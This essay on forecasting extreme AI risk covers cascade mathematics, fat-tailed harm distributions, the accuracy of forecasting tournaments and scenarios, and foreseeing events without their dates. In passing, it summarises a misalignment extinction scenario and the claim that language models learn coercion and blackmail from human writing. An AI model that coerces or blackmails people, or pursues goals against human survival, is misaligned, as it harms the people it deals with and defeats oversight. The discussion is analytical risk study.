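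Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will have a certain ability by 2030, and a 2% chance that the ability would lead to an extreme outcome. The risk is then 0.2%. Correcting for faster progress than expected might raise the first figure to 50%, and the risk to 1%. For 2100, the forecaster might already give the ability a 90% chance of arriving, so the same kind of correction could raise the risk by at most a ninth, unless arriving earlier makes the ability more dangerous. It might, since people would have less time to prepare, but the size of that effect depends on institutions and defences, which benchmark forecasts don't cover.

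### From capability to harm

Gradual progress in AI need not produce gradual harm. Suppose each failure in a network of computers causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures, as long as R is below 1. That is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Above 1, a single failure can spread until there is nothing left to fail. An increase in R from 0.5 to 0.6 barely matters, while the same increase from 0.95 to 1.05 changes everything. People who had tracked only the number of failures would see little happen for a long time, but the lengthening chains would be a warning to anyone who measured them.

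Sornette describes a similar change in rats. Nine rats given moderate doses of a drug that causes seizures had seizures whose energies followed a power law. Another 19, given the highest doses they could tolerate, had many more very large seizures than a power law would give. Extrapolating from the moderate doses would have missed those extra seizures. The experiment compared only two dose levels, so it doesn't show how abruptly the change sets in.

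Even a forecaster who gets the probability of a disaster right may know little about its size. Taleb (2019) objects to treating accuracy on yes-or-no questions as skill at judging harm in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 1% chance of an accident that kills more than a million people, and both expect the death toll to follow a power law, but they disagree about its tail exponent, μ. If the first forecaster assumes μ = 2, the average toll of such an accident is 2 million. If the second assumes μ = 1.1, it is 11 million. Both would receive the same score on the yes-or-no question. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that heavier tails can make moderately large deviations rarer while raising the total damage, so risk could grow during a run of quiet years.

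Uncertainty about growth rates can create heavy tails. If some harm grows as e^(rt), and the rate r follows an exponential distribution with parameter λ, the chance that the harm grows by more than a factor of x by time t is x^(−λ/t). This is a power law whose tail gets heavier as the forecast gets longer. Taleb and colleagues use the general point to explain why small errors in an epidemic's estimated growth rate become enormous errors in the predicted number of deaths. Similarly, a small error in the estimated rate of AI progress would become an enormous error in the forecast of any harm that grew exponentially with AI ability.

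But harm also depends on how people use a capability. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws helped defenders because Anthropic's partners had the model first, and it could have caused far more damage if attackers had had it first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society separately. If AI advances quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly, the economy might look normal while the risk grows, and outsiders would have few small surprises to learn from.

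In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) breaks the best-known extinction scenario into three steps: an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment, in which the system's goals conflict with human survival. The surprises of the past decade are mostly evidence about how soon the first steps could happen. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) doubt that catastrophe requires hostile machines. They observe that language models learn coercion and blackmail from human writing, along with cooperation. They think the main danger is that AGI would amplify human power and conflict, and remove the delays that have let inconsistent institutions survive. This could plausibly produce a dragon king, but benchmarks can't measure how much delay an institution needs to survive.

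### Whether accurate forecasters know more about the risk

If the people who forecast ordinary questions best also agreed about extreme risks, everyone else could follow them. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this in the XPT by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

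This is a fairly weak test. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant. Scores on 38 questions are also partly luck, which makes real relationships harder to detect. If a third of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14, too small to be significant. Most of the questions also weren't about AI. Still, nobody can cite the XPT to show that the better forecasters share their view.

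Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right and good short-term proxies are hard to find. A forecast of disaster can also lead people to prevent it, and a simple scoring rule would then count the forecast as a mistake.

Some people do have a good record of forecasting AI, but *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that this record covers capabilities and not politics, geopolitics or culture. Its main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. He correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, followed by agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, chatbots that would change people's political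 views, and an internet split into separate ideological systems. Propaganda increased less than he had feared, the split didn't happen, and he now thinks he was probably wrong about persuasion. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but China has not centralised its AI laboratories as the scenario predicted for mid-2026.

Nardo argues that people forecast capabilities well because they trusted straight-line trends on logarithmic graphs, and that no such trend exists for whether the United States and China will negotiate. Two scenarios by overlapping groups are a small sample, and some of the predicted social effects may still happen. But most of the listed errors were overestimates of how much AI would disrupt society, while the benchmark errors were mostly underestimates of AI progress. If anything, this is a reason not to apply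 the correction for underestimating the speed of capability progress to forecasts of harm.

### Foreseeing the kind of event but not its date

People can sometimes know what would cause an extreme event, and what it would look like, long before they can say when it will happen. *Mastering Uncertainty* compares this to medicine, where a good doctor recognises risk factors and symptoms without predicting the day a patient will fall ill. It also draws on a study of more than 500 disasters, which found that people had often seen signs of danger that their organisations then suppressed. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its seals increased sharply in the cold, but managers still launched it at 2 °C.

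The AI record offers some support for the idea that people can foresee a kind of event without knowing when it will happen. People had named an Olympiad gold medal and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as milestones long before AI reached them, in July 2025 and November 2026, and their forecasts were wrong mainly about the dates. For harms, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases in which a similar pattern has already caused serious damage. Sornette and Ouillon write that some dragon kings may occur at random times but at a steady rate, which would let us estimate the rate well without being able to predict the date. Taleb and colleagues partly agree, writing that some events, including pandemics, have stable, well-known properties but still can't be predicted.

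But a study of disasters can't show how reliable the warning signs were, because many organisations may have ignored similar signs without suffering a disaster, and nobody investigates those cases. A match between an event and a long list of dangers is also weak evidence of foresight, since whatever happens will probably resemble something on the list. Forecasters can be wrong about what kind of event will happen, as Kokotajlo has been so far in predicting an internet of separate ideological systems. And an ability can be missing from every list, since players of AI Dungeon found uses for GPT-3 that its makers hadn't tested.

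Taleb's deeper objection is that many different distributions fit the same past events but give different probabilities for larger ones. The rarer the event, the more its estimated probability depends on theory instead of data. Sornette's own account of tipping points adds to the difficulty, since he says a system's new state is generally completely different from its old one. Knowing the mechanism helps only if people can also use it to work out what to measure.

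This limited foresight is therefore most useful for dangers with close precedents, such as attacks on software or a market crash, and least useful for the effects of a superintelligence. It can be enough to justify precautions. Taleb and colleagues point to the Netherlands, where engineers design dikes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record, without knowing when the next great flood will come. The engineers can calculate those levels from past measurements. People preparing for an AI catastrophe can name several forms it might take, but they have no comparable measurements for calculating how strong their precautions should be.
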